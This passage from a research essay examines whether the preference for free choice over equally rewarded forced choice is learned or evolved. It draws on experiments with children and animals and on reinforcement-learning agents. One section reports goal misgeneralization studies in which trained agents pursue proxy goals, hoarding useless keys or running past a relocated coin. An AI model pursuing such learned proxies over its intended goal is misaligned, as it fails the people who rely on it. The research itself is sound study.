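The count of 20 also depends on how she classified the children, which she did by looking at graphs of their choices over several sessions. A boy she calls Ezra averaged 9 trials per session picking for himself and 5.7 letting the experimenter pick, and she counted him as preferring choice. Another boy, Max, averaged 8.4 and 5.4, almost the same ratio, but she counted him as indifferent. How steady each boy's choices were across sessions may justify classifying them differently, but some children were borderline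 cases.

Six of the 15 children under four were indifferent, compared with four of the 15 older ones. This difference is in the direction we would expect if children learn to like choosing, but it could easily be due to chance. The experiment was also too small to be a good test. Even if only one older child had been indifferent, Fisher's exact test, one of the two tests Ackerlund Brandt used, would have given a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

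In these experiments, as in some with adults, the alternative to choosing was letting another person choose. A preschool child who insists on taking the treat may want to keep an adult from taking it, which is different from enjoying a choice between identical treats.

### Giving children a history

Ackerlund Brandt then made the rewards unequal for 11 of the children. For 25 sessions, one option came with a plate of eight different treats the child liked, and the other came with two pieces of a treat the child liked much less. Some children got the better plate when they picked for themselves, and others got it when they let the experimenter pick. The children quickly learned to take the option with the better plate, whatever they had preferred before.

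She then put five identical treats on both plates again and repeated the original test. The table shows the average number of trials per session, out of 15, on which each child decided to pick for themselves.

| Child | Who picked from the better plate | Before | After |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Claire | Experimenter | 13.2 | 13.0 |
| Larra | Experimenter | 11.6 | 13.1 |
| Cole | Experimenter | 9.4 | 8.6 |
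| Kelly | Experimenter | 8.1 | 12.8 |
| Elle | Experimenter | 7.7 | 10.8 |
| Lucy | Child | 8.1 | 13.6 |
| Jody | Child | 6.9 | 10.3 |
| Jody, second history | Experimenter | 10.3 | 11.7 |
| Carrie | Child | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Carrie, second history | Experimenter | 9.7 | 11.2 |
| Cate | Child | 7.1 | 7.4 |
| Valerie | Child | 7.0 | 8.0 |

Another participant, Ezra, mostly picked for himself for four sessions after a history in which the experimenter's picks were better. He then split his choices about evenly between picking for himself and letting the experimenter pick.

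Lucy, Jody and Carrie chose for themselves more often after choosing had been rewarded more, as expected if the preference is learned. But Kelly and Elle also chose more often after choosing had been rewarded less, and their increases were as large as most of the others'. No child came to prefer the experimenter's picks.

Ackerlund Brandt suggests that Kelly and Elle had gone so long without choosing that choosing became more attractive, as food does to someone who hasn't eaten. This would resemble the pigeons' shift toward whatever they had not experienced recently. Taking the same test again could also have increased the children's preference for choosing. In the original test, four children at first picked both options about equally and later preferred choosing, without any special history. To separate these explanations, the experiment would have needed a group of children who only repeated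 the test after the same amount of time.

The training may also have taught the children very little about choosing. The plates were in full view behind the cards, so a child could always go to the better treats without learning who tended to pick them. Once the plates matched, looking for the better treats no longer gave a child a reason to prefer either side.

For four children whose preferences had not clearly changed, Ackerlund Brandt tried five shorter blocks of training, each followed by a single test session. Two children's preferences then shifted toward whoever's picks had been better in training. Larra's average fell from 13.1 to 8.2 after the experimenter's picks had been better, and Cate's rose from 7.4 to 10.0 after her own had been better. The other two children's preferences shifted the opposite way, with Cole's average rising from 8.6 to 10.8 and Valerie's falling from 8.0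 to 7.0.

Drifke, Gifford and Tiger (2018), in *Shifting preferences for choice-making opportunities through histories of differential reinforcer quality*, tested the same idea with five preschool children. Kim and colleagues count this experiment and four others as successful changes of preference. The four include both experiments by Karsina's group and a journal version of Ackerlund Brandt's. That judgement is too generous for Ackerlund Brandt's children, because a history that favoured the experimenter's picks never led them to prefer those picks.

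The same review reports that 103 of 131 participants, or 79%, preferred choice. That figure is probably a little high. It counts 11 children twice, once among Ackerlund Brandt's 30 and again in the group with new histories, and it lists all seven of Karsina's students as preferring choice, although none did before the training. Removing those repeats and three more from the experiments by Tiger and colleagues, and counting Karsina's students as not preferring choice, gives 86 of 117, or about 74%.

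### From childhood to adulthood

Older children and adults have had many more chances than younger children to learn when choosing is useful. Nussenbaum and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity to the Instrumental Value of Choice Increases Across Development*, tested 92 people aged 10 to 25 in person and then repeated the experiment online with 150 people aged 8 to 25. Participants learned about rewards and decided whether to make choices themselves. The benefit of choosing varied, so the researchers could measure both how much people liked to choose in general and how well they adjusted to that benefit.

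A single overall percentage would mix these two things together. Regression can separate them by estimating how preference changes as choosing becomes more useful. In its simplest form,

log-odds of picking free choice = b + s × A,

where A is the extra reward available from choosing. The bias b is the preference that remains when A is zero and choosing has no advantage. The sensitivity s is how strongly a person responds when choosing becomes more or less useful.

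Suppose a child and an adult both have a bias of 0.6, but the child has a sensitivity of 2 and the adult has a sensitivity of 6. When choosing brings no extra reward, both pick free choice 65% of the time. When choosing adds 0.2 of a reward, the child picks it 73% of the time and the adult 86%. When it reduces the reward by 0.2, the child picks it 55% of the time and the adult 35%. Adults would therefore seem to like choice more than children in an experiment where choosing always increased the reward, and less in one where it always reduced the reward, even though their bias is the same.

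Using both regression and computational models of learning, Nussenbaum and colleagues found that participants of all ages overvalued choosing, and that the size of this bias stayed much the same from childhood to early adulthood. They also found that older participants were better at picking free choice when it could help them, but didn't seem to like choice any more for its own sake.

A constant bias is evidence against the idea that people keep learning to like choosing throughout adolescence. It is less informative about earlier years, because even an eight-year-old has made many useful choices and could already have learned the preference. The bias could also change slightly with age without being detected, since an experiment with 150 people would miss a correlation of 0.2 between age and bias about three times in ten. Finally, the experiments compared people of different ages instead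 of following the same people as they grew up, so differences between generations could hide or mimic an effect of age.

Nussenbaum and colleagues interpret the bias as intrinsic value, but participants could have learned it before the experiment. The same is true of the fitted bonus for free choice.

### Subjects with few useful choices

All the people and animals in these experiments had already had useful choices. Even the youngest children had spent years reaching for some toys and refusing some foods, and 25 sessions with treats add little to that history. The experiments show that experience can change the preference, as differences between countries also suggest, but not whether experience created it.

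The closest evidence on people who have had few useful choices comes from adults with intellectual disabilities, whose carers often decide things for them. Ackerlund Brandt describes a 1995 experiment by Smith, Iwata and Shore in which such adults did a simple task for favourite foods. They worked about as much when a researcher picked the food as when they picked it themselves. Smith and colleagues suggested that some participants had made too few choices, or too few that turned out well, to develop a preference for choosing.

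However, the test may have been unable to detect a preference, because it offered one condition at a time and a person who will work hard for a favourite food may do so whoever picks it. In 1973, Brigham and Sherman found that two kindergarten boys worked equally hard for sweets whether they or the experimenter had selected them. But when the boys could switch between the two arrangements, both worked more for the sweets they could select themselves. The adults in the 1995 experiment might have done the same if they had been able to switch.

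## Learned value or evolved drive

The preference for free choice when rewards are equal could be a learned value or an evolved drive. Every subject in these experiments had made useful choices before and also had ancestors who benefited from choosing, so finding the preference is not enough to tell these explanations apart. They differ in when the preference should first appear, how long it should last and what could remove it.

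### How a learned preference could outlast its usefulness

Catania and Sagvolden suggest that animals may learn that free choice provides what they want at the moment more often than forced choice does. For example, a young bird with several places to peck will usually eat better than one with a single place. The sight of several things to peck then becomes a conditioned reinforcer, and its cached value carries over to similar situations, including the free-choice side of an experiment.

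The extra value can survive for a while after choice stops paying, but ordinary learning should gradually remove it. Suppose a subject enters an experiment with a learned premium of 1/6, the value of being able to choose in the earlier example of two visible rewards between 0 and 1. Free and forced choice now pay the same, so each visit to the free side is disappointing by the size of the premium, on average. With a learning rate of 0.1, each visit removes a tenth of what is left. After n visits,

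premium = 1/6 × 0.9ⁿ.

The premium falls to 0.058 after ten visits and first drops below 0.01 after 27, when it is 0.0097. Doubling the starting premium would delay this by only seven visits.

The simplest learned account has trouble explaining the results of Munuera and colleagues. When rewards were uncertain, their volunteers had about 48 free-choice trials in training, which by this account should have reduced the premium to about 0.001. Yet they preferred the free square from the first test trials, and in the second experiment free choice seemed to be worth about 0.13 of a reward. For a premium that started at 1/6 to still be that large after 48 visits, the learning rate would have to be about 0.005. That is too slow for the volunteers to have worked out which image was better in about a dozen trials, as they did.

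### What could slow the fading

The calculation assumes that the subject corrects the premium on every visit. Corrections would be much rarer if the cached value belonged to choice in general and changed only a little with each new setting. If a whole experiment counted as one update, a volunteer would still have a premium of 0.15 after one experiment, and the premium would take 27 experiments to fall below 0.01.

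People may also learn that choice brings no extra reward in one experiment while still expecting it to do so elsewhere. That would explain why the preference returns in a new experiment, but not why it lasts within one, because a person who had learned that the free-choice square had no advantage should have stopped favouring it.

Choosing also continues to bring extra reward outside the laboratory. If a fraction f of a subject's choices bring no extra reward and the rest bring 1/6 on average, the general premium settles around (1 − f)/6, or 0.15 when one choice in ten is useless. This argument applies best to people, who go home after an hour and make useful choices, such as what to have for dinner. A laboratory pigeon probably has fewer useful choices between sessions.

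Finally, the loss of an advantage is harder to notice than the loss of food. An animal soon loses interest in a conditioned reinforcer that stops leading to food. In the equal-reward experiments, both sides still lead to food, and only the difference between them is gone. If each side is rewarded half the time, a subject would need about 72 tries on each to be fairly sure that one isn't rewarded 1/6 more often. But when the reward was certain, volunteers needed very few trials to see that the sides were equal, and their preference was just as strong.

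A learned preference for choice could last through an experiment if it applied to choice in general and barely changed in response to results within the experiment. The people in these experiments would then learn about the images quickly but revise their liking for choice very slowly. That is possible, but no experiment has measured the two learning rates separately.

### A built-in desire for control

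Psychologists had a similar argument about curiosity in the mid-twentieth century. Clark Hull's influential theory traced all behaviour to bodily needs such as hunger and thirst, or to things animals had learned to associate with satisfying them. But hungry rats sometimes explored a new place instead of eating, and monkeys worked for hours on mechanical puzzles without reward. In an experiment described in *Stimulation Drives*, isolated monkeys preferred a lever that let them hear their colony to one that did nothing.

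White (1959), in *Motivation reconsidered*, proposed that people also have effectance motivation, a drive to have effects on their surroundings. *Robert Winthrop White* (Harvard Department of Psychology) contrasts his view of competence as a fundamental drive with psychoanalysis's emphasis on sex and aggression. Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019) trace the idea to Robert Woodworth, who wrote in 1918 about the "pleasure of being a cause" and considered such activity innate.

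Effectance, the motive to cause things to happen, explains a preference for control better than it explains a preference for choosing between equally good options. A pigeon that gets food by pecking a single key causes the food to appear, just as a pigeon with two keys does. If pigeons cared only about causing things, they should not prefer having a second key.

In *Born to Choose* (2010), Lauren Leotti, Sheena Iyengar and Kevin Ochsner argue that the desire for control is innate rather than learned, partly because it appears in animals and very young infants. In one experiment, four-month-old infants learned that something they did produced a reward. They became upset when the rewards kept coming but no longer depended on what they did.

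The infants' reaction shows that control matters to people long before they can absorb a culture's ideas about freedom, but not that they are born wanting it. The infants had four months of experience, including crying and being fed, and had just learned to expect control in the experiment. They may also have been upset because a familiar pattern had changed. And the experiment took away their control over a reward, not a choice between equally good rewards.

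Leotti, Iyengar and Ochsner also use evidence from captive animals. Animals with access to an extra area paced less, played together more and had lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol. Species that range widely in the wild tend to pace more in captivity and lose more of their young. These findings are good reasons to give captive animals more freedom, but an extra area also provides space, exercise and new things to explore, so an animal could benefit from it without valuing the choice between two areas.

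Some researchers doubt that the desire for choice is a basic part of human nature. *Formalizing the fundamental Faustian bargain* cites equally strong evidence that people often don't want to choose, and notes that societies depend on people letting others make some choices for them in return for security. People could still have a drive to choose, just as they have a drive to eat but sometimes skip meals for good reasons. An evolved drive is harder to reconcile with the sizeable minority who would pay to avoid choosing between two lotteries they liked equally.

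Wanting to have choices may also differ from wanting to make them. In a healthcare survey that Leotti, Iyengar and Ochsner cite, 95.6% of 823 participants said that having choices was extremely important, but only 30.3% said the same about making them. A patient may want several treatments to be available and still want a doctor to decide. Option value would produce that preference, so the 95.6% figure is weak evidence for a drive.

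### Why changing needs make control useful

To argue that the preference for free choice evolved, one has to explain how it would have helped. Mistry and Liljeholm ask the reader to imagine having just eaten a large meal with nothing to drink. Water is now more attractive than food, but a few hours later the reverse may be true. Someone who can take one action to get food and another to get water can switch as their needs change. Giovanni and Liljeholm likewise suggest that the preference may have given animals a selective advantage, because the value of things like food keeps changing.

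Control can be an advantage even when the rewards are equally valuable in the long run. Suppose an animal needs food half the time and water the other half, and gets 1 unit of benefit from whichever it needs and nothing from the other. If one action produces food and the other produces water, the animal can always get 1 unit. If both actions produce food, it gets 1/2 a unit on average, so control is worth 1/2 a unit.

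The changing-needs argument explains why control is useful, but not why an animal would have to like it for its own sake. An animal that could foresee its thirst would prefer the place with water for that reason, and Liljeholm's planning model fits people's room choices without assuming that they also like control itself. The argument also applies less well to two keys that give the same grain, because switching between them never satisfies a different need.

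### When selection would favour a reward for choice

A built-in liking could help an animal that can't foresee its needs. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, explain the general principle with simulated learners. They separate fitness, which is a measure of reproductive success, from reward, the signal that a learner tries to increase. The best reward function r* is the one whose rewards lead the learner to the greatest fitness:

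r* = argmaxᵣ E[F(h)].

Here h is everything that happens in a learner's lifetime when it learns from reward function r, F(h) is the fitness of that lifetime, and E is the average over the environments the learner might be born into. "Argmax" means the r that makes this average largest. A reward function that rewards only fitness is one of the candidates, so the best candidate does at least as well. It can do better if the learner has a short life or can't observe everything it needs to know.

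Singh and colleagues simulated a learner on a grid with two boxes and measured its fitness by the number of meals it ate. To eat, it had to open a closed box and take the food on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes held no food for the first 10,000 of the learner's 20,000 steps. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions and found that the best one also encouraged opening boxes. This function subtracted 0.05 for an ordinary hungry step but only 0.01 when a box was half open. Learners with this reward practised opening the boxes while they were empty and could use them as soon as food appeared.

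In a second simulation, a learner looked for worms that it could see only when it reached them. After it ate one, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. A learner rewarded only for eating kept predicting worms where it had found them before, got stuck, and ate an average of 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps. One that moved at random ate 60.5. The best reward function mostly rewarded actions the learner had not tried recently, with a smaller reward for eating. The learner with this reward function ate 408.7.

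These results show that selection can favour rewards for things that don't directly increase fitness, but not that it has favoured a reward for choice. The researchers decided which features a reward function could use, such as open boxes or actions not tried recently, and the number of available actions wasn't one of them. A more direct test would allow a reward for having more than one useful action and check whether selection favoured it.

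An inborn bonus for choice would probably survive only where animals were slow to learn the benefit of choice for themselves. At a learning rate of 0.1, an animal born with no liking for choice would come within 0.01 of the full premium of 1/6 after 27 useful choices. A bonus would help during those first choices, but afterwards the animal would count part of the benefit twice and overvalue choice. Selection would be more likely to favour a bonus if the benefits were rare, came much later or depended on needs the animal couldn't foresee.

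### Innate preferences that fade

An animal could be born expecting choice to bring high rewards, rather than finding choice itself rewarding. Singh and colleagues discuss a similar difference in artificial learners. Programmers sometimes add shaping rewards, which guide a learner without changing which behaviour is best. These have the same effect as giving the learner different starting estimates, which experience eventually corrects. But a built-in reward arrives on every trial, so learning doesn't remove it.

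An innate expectation that choice brings better rewards would fade with experience of equal rewards, just as a learned one would. For example, if a newly hatched chick preferred two keys to one but lost the preference after 30 visits in which both options gave equal food, the preference would be innate without being a lasting drive to choose.

### An evolved learning rule

The preference for choice may also be a side effect of a useful learning rule that animals evolved, such as learning more from rewards that follow their own choices.

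Some of the evidence in *Born to Choose* fits this possibility. People tend to like something more after choosing it, and researchers have found the same change in preschool children and monkeys. It also occurs in people with amnesia who can't remember choosing, and in people who were distracted when they chose. This suggests that the change is fairly automatic and doesn't require people to justify their decisions to themselves. But the increased liking is for the chosen item, and it would still have to spread to the opportunity to choose.

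In this account, an animal would need experience of making its own choices to develop the preference. The rewards would only have to be uncertain, so that some came as a pleasant surprise, and would not have to be better than those from forced choices.

### How the accounts can combine

Catania and Sagvolden thought the preference could come from learning, evolution or both. *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control* (2019) combines the two, proposing that choice has some inherent appeal, which leads people to seek it out. When a choice turns out well, the prediction error strengthens the preference. *Born to Choose* also allows for learning, describing good results as reinforcing both the chosen action and the opportunity to choose. It accepts that experience and culture can change how much a person wants control.

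Suppose the extra value of free choice is b + L, where b is a built-in bonus and L is what the subject has learned to add or subtract. If b is 0.05 and forced choice used to bring more reward, L might be −0.15, and the subject would prefer forced choice. If L moves a tenth of the way back to zero on each free visit once the rewards become equal, the subject will prefer free choice again after 11 visits. A temporary reversal would therefore not show that b is zero. The recovery could also take a long time, because a subject that avoids the free side rarely finds out that it has improved.

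### A learned preference can still be intrinsic

How a preference began doesn't determine whether it is instrumental now. Many people first want money for what it buys, but a miser may keep saving with no plan to spend it. Similarly, someone might learn to like choosing because it usually leads to better outcomes, and later want to choose even when they know it won't improve the outcome.

A useful test is whether a person still wants to choose after learning that choice has no advantage. If they lose interest, they valued choice for its expected results. If they still want it after plenty of experience, its value has become intrinsic in the sense used here, whatever its origin. Cached values make the test harder to interpret, because a person can know that an option is no better and still be drawn to it out of habit. Singh and colleagues reserve "intrinsic reward" for rewards that are built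 in from birth, so in their terms a learned liking for choice would be a secondary reward.

A preference for choice could also be evolved but instrumental. An animal might be born expecting choice to bring benefits, and its preference would then fade if choice led to nothing. *Internal control beliefs shape positive affect and associated neural dynamics* describes how the usefulness of control led researchers to the idea that choice has intrinsic value. That usefulness is a good reason to look for an intrinsic value, but an animal that valued choice only as a means would also benefit from control.

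### Predictions that could separate the accounts

The table compares what each account predicts for animals and people. The learned-value predictions assume that the subject corrects its estimates at an ordinary rate.

| Test | Learned value | Built-in reward for choice | Built-in learning rule | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First encounter with a choice | No preference | Preference once the subject recognizes the choice | No preference | Not tested in inexperienced subjects |
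| Long training with equal rewards | Fades | Lasts | Lasts if rewards are uncertain | Lasts, even when rewards are certain; favours a built-in reward |
| History of better rewards from forced choice | Forced choice stays preferred for a while | Free-choice preference recovers once rewards are equal | Free-choice preference redevelops if rewards are uncertain | Mixed |
| Growing up without useful choices | No preference | Preference | Develops after uncertain rewards from free choices | Not properly tested |
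| New settings | Carries over to similar ones | Appears wherever the subject recognizes a choice | Develops again or carries over | Carries over; fits all three |

The persistence of the preference through long training is the best evidence for a built-in reward. Pigeons kept shifting toward free choice over many sessions in which every link ended with food, and the volunteers' preference didn't decline within a block. But this counts only against a learned value that changes at an ordinary rate, because a very general learned value that changes slowly would also persist.

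An animal's early responses to free choice are hard to interpret because even an animal born liking choice must learn which signal leads to one. Similarly, an animal born liking sugar must learn which lever produces it. The monkeys that took hundreds of trials to prefer the free icon may have been learning what the icons meant. The volunteers who preferred free choice from the start of the test had already been through training and had years of experience outside it, so their preference may have been learned.

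Experiments in which training favoured one option give some support to both accounts. In the main experiments, training that favoured free choice gave most students a lasting preference for it, but training that favoured forced choice did not produce a similar preference for forced choice. This could be because learning adds to a built-in liking more easily than it cancels it, but the order and design of the training could also explain the difference.

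With their third pair of icons, monkeys preferred the free-choice icon within the first 40 choices, so the preference can carry over to new signals. *Internality and the internalisation of failure* describes learned helplessness as animals learning that one environment is uncontrollable and applying this to new ones. Animals can therefore form general expectations about control, which the learned account requires, but this doesn't show that they form a general liking for choice.

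The most informative experiment would be to rear animals with different experiences of choice. Newly hatched chicks would suit it because they can walk and peck almost immediately. One group could choose between feeders, one of which was always better, while a second group chose just as often between identical feeders. Both groups would get the same total amount of food. If only the first group later preferred free choice when rewards were equal, the preference would depend on choices having been useful. If both groups preferred it, the result would favour either a built-in reward for choosing or a built-in learning rule. Having every feeder deliver food every time would help separate these two explanations, because a learning rule that amplifies pleasant surprises would then have little effect.

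No experiment could remove every useful choice from a chick's life. A chick that walks toward warmth has already benefited from choosing a direction, and raising it without any such opportunity might harm its general ability to learn. It is more realistic to compare chicks raised with many useful choices to chicks raised with few, which would still show whether the preference for choice grows with the benefits of choosing.

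### What similarity across species shows

Pigeons, hens, rats, monkeys and people have all shown some preference for free choice. Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor more than 300 million years ago, so the preference may be very old, or it may have evolved more than once because it was useful.

But all these species also learn from rewards, and having several actions available usually helps an animal get them, so each species could have learned to prefer choice. A pigeon and a dog can both learn to come at the rattle of a food tin, though neither inherited a preference for that sound. *Born to Choose* argues that animals and infants want control before they could have learned any cultural values. That is a good argument against culture as the only source of the preference, but an animal can learn from rewards without a culture.

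The similarity should therefore change our view very little. Suppose, to use invented figures, that we would have a 90% chance of finding the preference in all these species if it is built in and an 80% chance if it is learned. If we initially thought there was a 50% probability that it is built in, finding it would raise that to about 53% (0.45/(0.45 + 0.40)). The species are also less alike than they first appear. Capuchins showed no clear preference when the computer repeated an order they had chosen themselves, and pigeons avoided choice when one option was a tiny immediate meal.

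Comparing species could be more informative if the animals grew up in the same conditions. A species that has eaten one kind of food for many generations has gained less from choosing among foods than a close relative with a varied diet. If choice had been equally useful to the tested animals of both species during their own lives, the learned account would predict similar preferences, while a built-in reward for choosing should be weaker in the species with the narrow diet. The experimenters would also have to check that both species learned equally quickly, since a slower learner would take longer to discover that choice was useful.

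## What the two explanations predict for trained AI agents

Experiments on artificial agents could separate the two explanations more cleanly than experiments on animals. Any chick makes useful choices as it grows up, but an artificial agent can start without having made any. Programmers control everything the agent experiences. They also write its reward function and learning rule, which do for an agent roughly what evolution does for an animal.

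An agent can take the same two-stage test as a person, with a free state where two buttons work and a forced state where only one does. If the preference for free choice is a learned value, an agent trained on many tasks where choosing increases reward should also prefer free choice in new tasks where it doesn't. Enough corrective training should remove the preference. If the programmers freeze the agent's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, the preference should last because the agent can no longer unlearn it.

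If the preference for free choice requires an evolved drive, ordinary training should not produce that preference. The agent would prefer free choice only if its reward or learning rule contained an equivalent of the drive. Programmers could add one, or an automated search over reward functions could find one, as the search by Singh and colleagues found a reward for opening boxes.

### Exact values and noisy ones

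The simplest agent keeps a table with one value for each state. If its values are exact and its reward includes no bonus for choosing, both states have a value of 0.5 when every button gives a reward half the time, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. It might still appear to have a preference, because many programs break ties by taking the first action in a list. Such an agent would always pick the free state if that came first, and would switch to the other state if the programmers swapped the order.

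An agent that uses a table with a separate entry for each state also can't transfer a learned preference to new tasks. It could complete thousands of tasks where choosing earns more reward and still start a new one with no preference, because the entries for the new states are blank. To transfer the preference, an agent has to detect something the tasks share, such as the number of working buttons. Neural networks can do this because they use the same weights for every state. So the learned account predicts a lasting preference only in agents that can generalize.

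Most agents' value estimates are noisy. With two equally good buttons, the maximization bias in Q-learning raises the estimated value of the free-choice state by about 0.56 standard deviations of the noise. The increase is about 1.03 with four buttons and about 1.54 with ten. Such an agent should therefore prefer larger sets of identical buttons, even though its reward doesn't favour choice.

Experience shrinks this error when an agent stores its value estimates in a table, but a neural network also makes errors because it has to fit many states at once. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) reports that a Q-learning agent with a deep network substantially overestimated values in some Atari games. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) explains that taking the maximum lets such errors spread and accumulate.

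Van Hasselt introduced double Q-learning in 2010 to remove the overestimate. The agent keeps two separate sets of estimates, using the first to select the best button and the second to value it. If a button looks good in the first set only by chance, the second set probably doesn't contain the same mistake. According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), this separation can remove the upward bias whatever the source of the errors.

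With equally good buttons, double Q-learning should produce no preference on average, although individual agents may lean either way by chance. With unequal buttons, it can slightly undervalue choice. Suppose one free button gives a reward 60% of the time and the other 50%, the forced button gives one 60% of the time, and each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.1. The first set of estimates will rank the worse free button higher about 24% of the time, so the free state gets an average value of 0.6 − 0.24 × 0.1 = 0.576. Ordinary Q-learning would value it at 0.620, so an ordinary agent would lean toward free choice while a double Q-learning agent would lean toward forced choice.

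The correction works less well in deep networks. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes Double DQN, a widely used version, as only partly reducing the bias. Double DQN's two estimates come from a network and an older copy of the same network, so they tend to share errors.

### Agents with a reward for variety

Some programmers reward an agent for varying its actions, which helps it explore. They measure variety by entropy, −Σ π ln π, where π is the probability of each action. Entropy is 0 when only one action is available and ln 2 (about 0.69) when two actions are equally likely.

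Suppose the agent's return, the total reward it learns to increase, includes entropy multiplied by a weight w. If Q is the value of each button, the best achievable value of a state is

V = w ln Σ exp(Q/w).

This equals 0.5 + w ln 2 for two buttons worth 0.5 each and 0.5 for one such button, so the agent values a second, equally good button at w ln 2. With w at 0.19, the premium is 0.13 of a reward, about the same as the bonus that would explain the volunteers' choices in the experiment by Munuera and colleagues. Further training won't remove this premium, because the agent collects the extra reward every time it has two buttons to choose from.

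If entropy in the first stage counts too, the agent picks the free state two times in three, whatever the value of w, because it spreads its choices evenly over three equally good routes, two of which go through the free state. The volunteers' rate was close to this when every image paid equally, at 65%, but not when the free buttons paid at different rates. When one free button pays 75% of the time and the other 25%, an agent with w at 0.19 picks the free state 52% of the time, while the volunteers picked the free square 62% of the time. When the buttons pay 100% and 0% of the time, the agent's rate is 50% and the volunteers' was 66%. A reward for variety therefore doesn't explain the volunteers' behaviour.

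Many programs leave entropy out of the return and use it only in the policy loss, which training reduces by adjusting the agent's action probabilities. This makes the agent's actions more random in each state, but the agent gets no extra return for reaching a state with two buttons. It may even avoid choice, because its randomness sometimes makes it press a worse button.

The table shows how much more each agent would value the free state than the forced one, in units of one reward. The forced button gives a reward as often as the better free button.

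| Agent | All buttons pay 50% | Free buttons pay 75% and 25% | Free buttons pay 100% and 0% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Exact values, no bonus | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Double Q-learning, independent estimates (s = 0.1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Entropy in the return (w = 0.19) | +0.13 | +0.01 | 0 |
| Entropy only in the policy loss (w = 0.19) | 0 | −0.03 | −0.01 |

### When equal payoffs don't correct a preference

How easily an agent loses a learned preference should depend on whether it learned values or action probabilities. An agent that compares values will correct an inflated value for free choice even when rewards are equal. Other agents learn action probabilities directly through policy gradient, which makes an action more likely when it earns more reward than the alternatives.

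Suppose such an agent picks the free state with probability p, and the free and forced states give average rewards of F and C. Its expected reward is pF + (1 − p)C, which changes with p at the rate F − C. When the average rewards are equal, this rate is zero, so training doesn't push p up or down. If earlier tasks left p at 0.9, it should stay near 0.9 apart from random drift.

Corrective training for this kind of agent therefore has to include tasks where preferring free choice lowers the reward. An entropy term in the policy loss would also help, by pulling p back toward one half. A preference can last through long training with equal payoffs without being built in. If animals and people learn some preferences this way, their lasting preference for free choice is weaker evidence for an evolved drive than it seems.

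### Keys and chests

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the closest experiment on trained agents, which involved keys instead of choices. The agents trained in mazes that contained keys and chests. Opening a chest used up one key and was the only way to earn a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The agents were then tested, without further training, in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

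The agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys had no use. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which were only a display of the keys it already held.

This fits the learned account. The agents collected more keys than they could use, even though the programmers had not rewarded keys, and they could not unlearn this because their weights were frozen. But they may never have learned when to stop, since leaving a key behind had never been worthwhile in training. A spare key also differs from a second button, which adds another action rather than more of the same resource. The experiment shows that agents can keep pursuing something that was useful in training, but it doesn't show that having a choice is one of those things.

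In another game, CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin that earned the reward was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents usually ran past it to the end. Each agent had a critic, which estimated how good a situation was, and an actor, which picked the actions. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there, so it had cached a value for a place that no longer led to reward.

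However, the actor's choices didn't match the critic's values. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the spot to which the critic assigned the highest value. An agent's behaviour is therefore an unreliable guide to its stored values, and a free-choice experiment should record both.

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' pursuit of it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in new levels. But a CoinRun agent that ignored the coin lost its reward, whereas an agent that prefers free choice loses nothing when payoffs are equal, so the same small amount of variety in training might not correct that preference.

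*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a later version of keys and chests with a second reward function, the proxy goal, that rewards keys as well as chests. In most mazes with three keys and ten chests, the two reward functions favour similar behaviour. In mazes with ten keys and three chests, the proxy favours long detours to collect every key. Researchers can therefore compare a trained agent's behaviour with what would be best for an agent that values keys for their own sake. A free-choice experiment could do the same with a proxy goal that adds a reward for choosing.

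### Learning more from one's own picks

Training can also produce one of the learning rules that might explain the preference in people. *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Claude v1.3, an early language model, played imaginary slot machines. Each prompt listed the results so far and asked for the next pick. The model's weights didn't change, so it could learn only from this list.

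In one version, half the results came from the model's own picks and half from visits where "someone else" played. Schubert and colleagues fitted learning rates to the model's picks. After its own picks, the rates were 0.35 for outcomes better than expected and 0.08 for worse ones. After the other player's picks, a single rate for both kinds of outcome fitted best. At the rates for its own picks, the learned value of a machine that pays half the time would settle at about 0.35/(0.35 + 0.08) = 0.81. An agent that carried this overestimate back to the first stage would strongly prefer free choice. But the experiment had no such stage, so it measured how the model learned without testing whether it preferred free choice.

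Schubert and colleagues then trained small transformers, the type of network that language models use, on slot-machine tasks alone, rewarding only total winnings. These agents also learned more from good news than from bad after free choices, but equally from both after forced ones. They had never seen human text, so they could not have imitated people. Schubert and colleagues suggest that the bias may be a rational strategy in these tasks.

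This makes it harder to distinguish a learned preference from an evolved one. Training shaped the transformers' weights over many tasks, much as evolution shapes a brain over many lives. The weights then determined how each agent learned within a new task. Training would have produced any preference that came from this bias, but within any one task the preference would act like a built-in learning rule.

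The results have two weaknesses. Vidal-Perez and colleagues showed that a habit of repeating earlier picks can look like biased learning, and the fitted models had no term for such a habit. For the language model, the other player's winnings didn't count toward the total, so the other player's outcomes differed from the model's own in whether they counted as well as in who had chosen.

*Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) found something closer to a cached value. Models learned about options in fixed pairs and then chose among new combinations of them. Like people in an earlier study, they were biased toward options that had been the better one in their original pair, which suggests that a value based on old comparisons can influence a language model's later choices.

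### Tests on language models

A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment in which a reinforcement learner or language model could pick between free and forced choice with equal rewards. In the closest tests, researchers ask language models which tasks they prefer.

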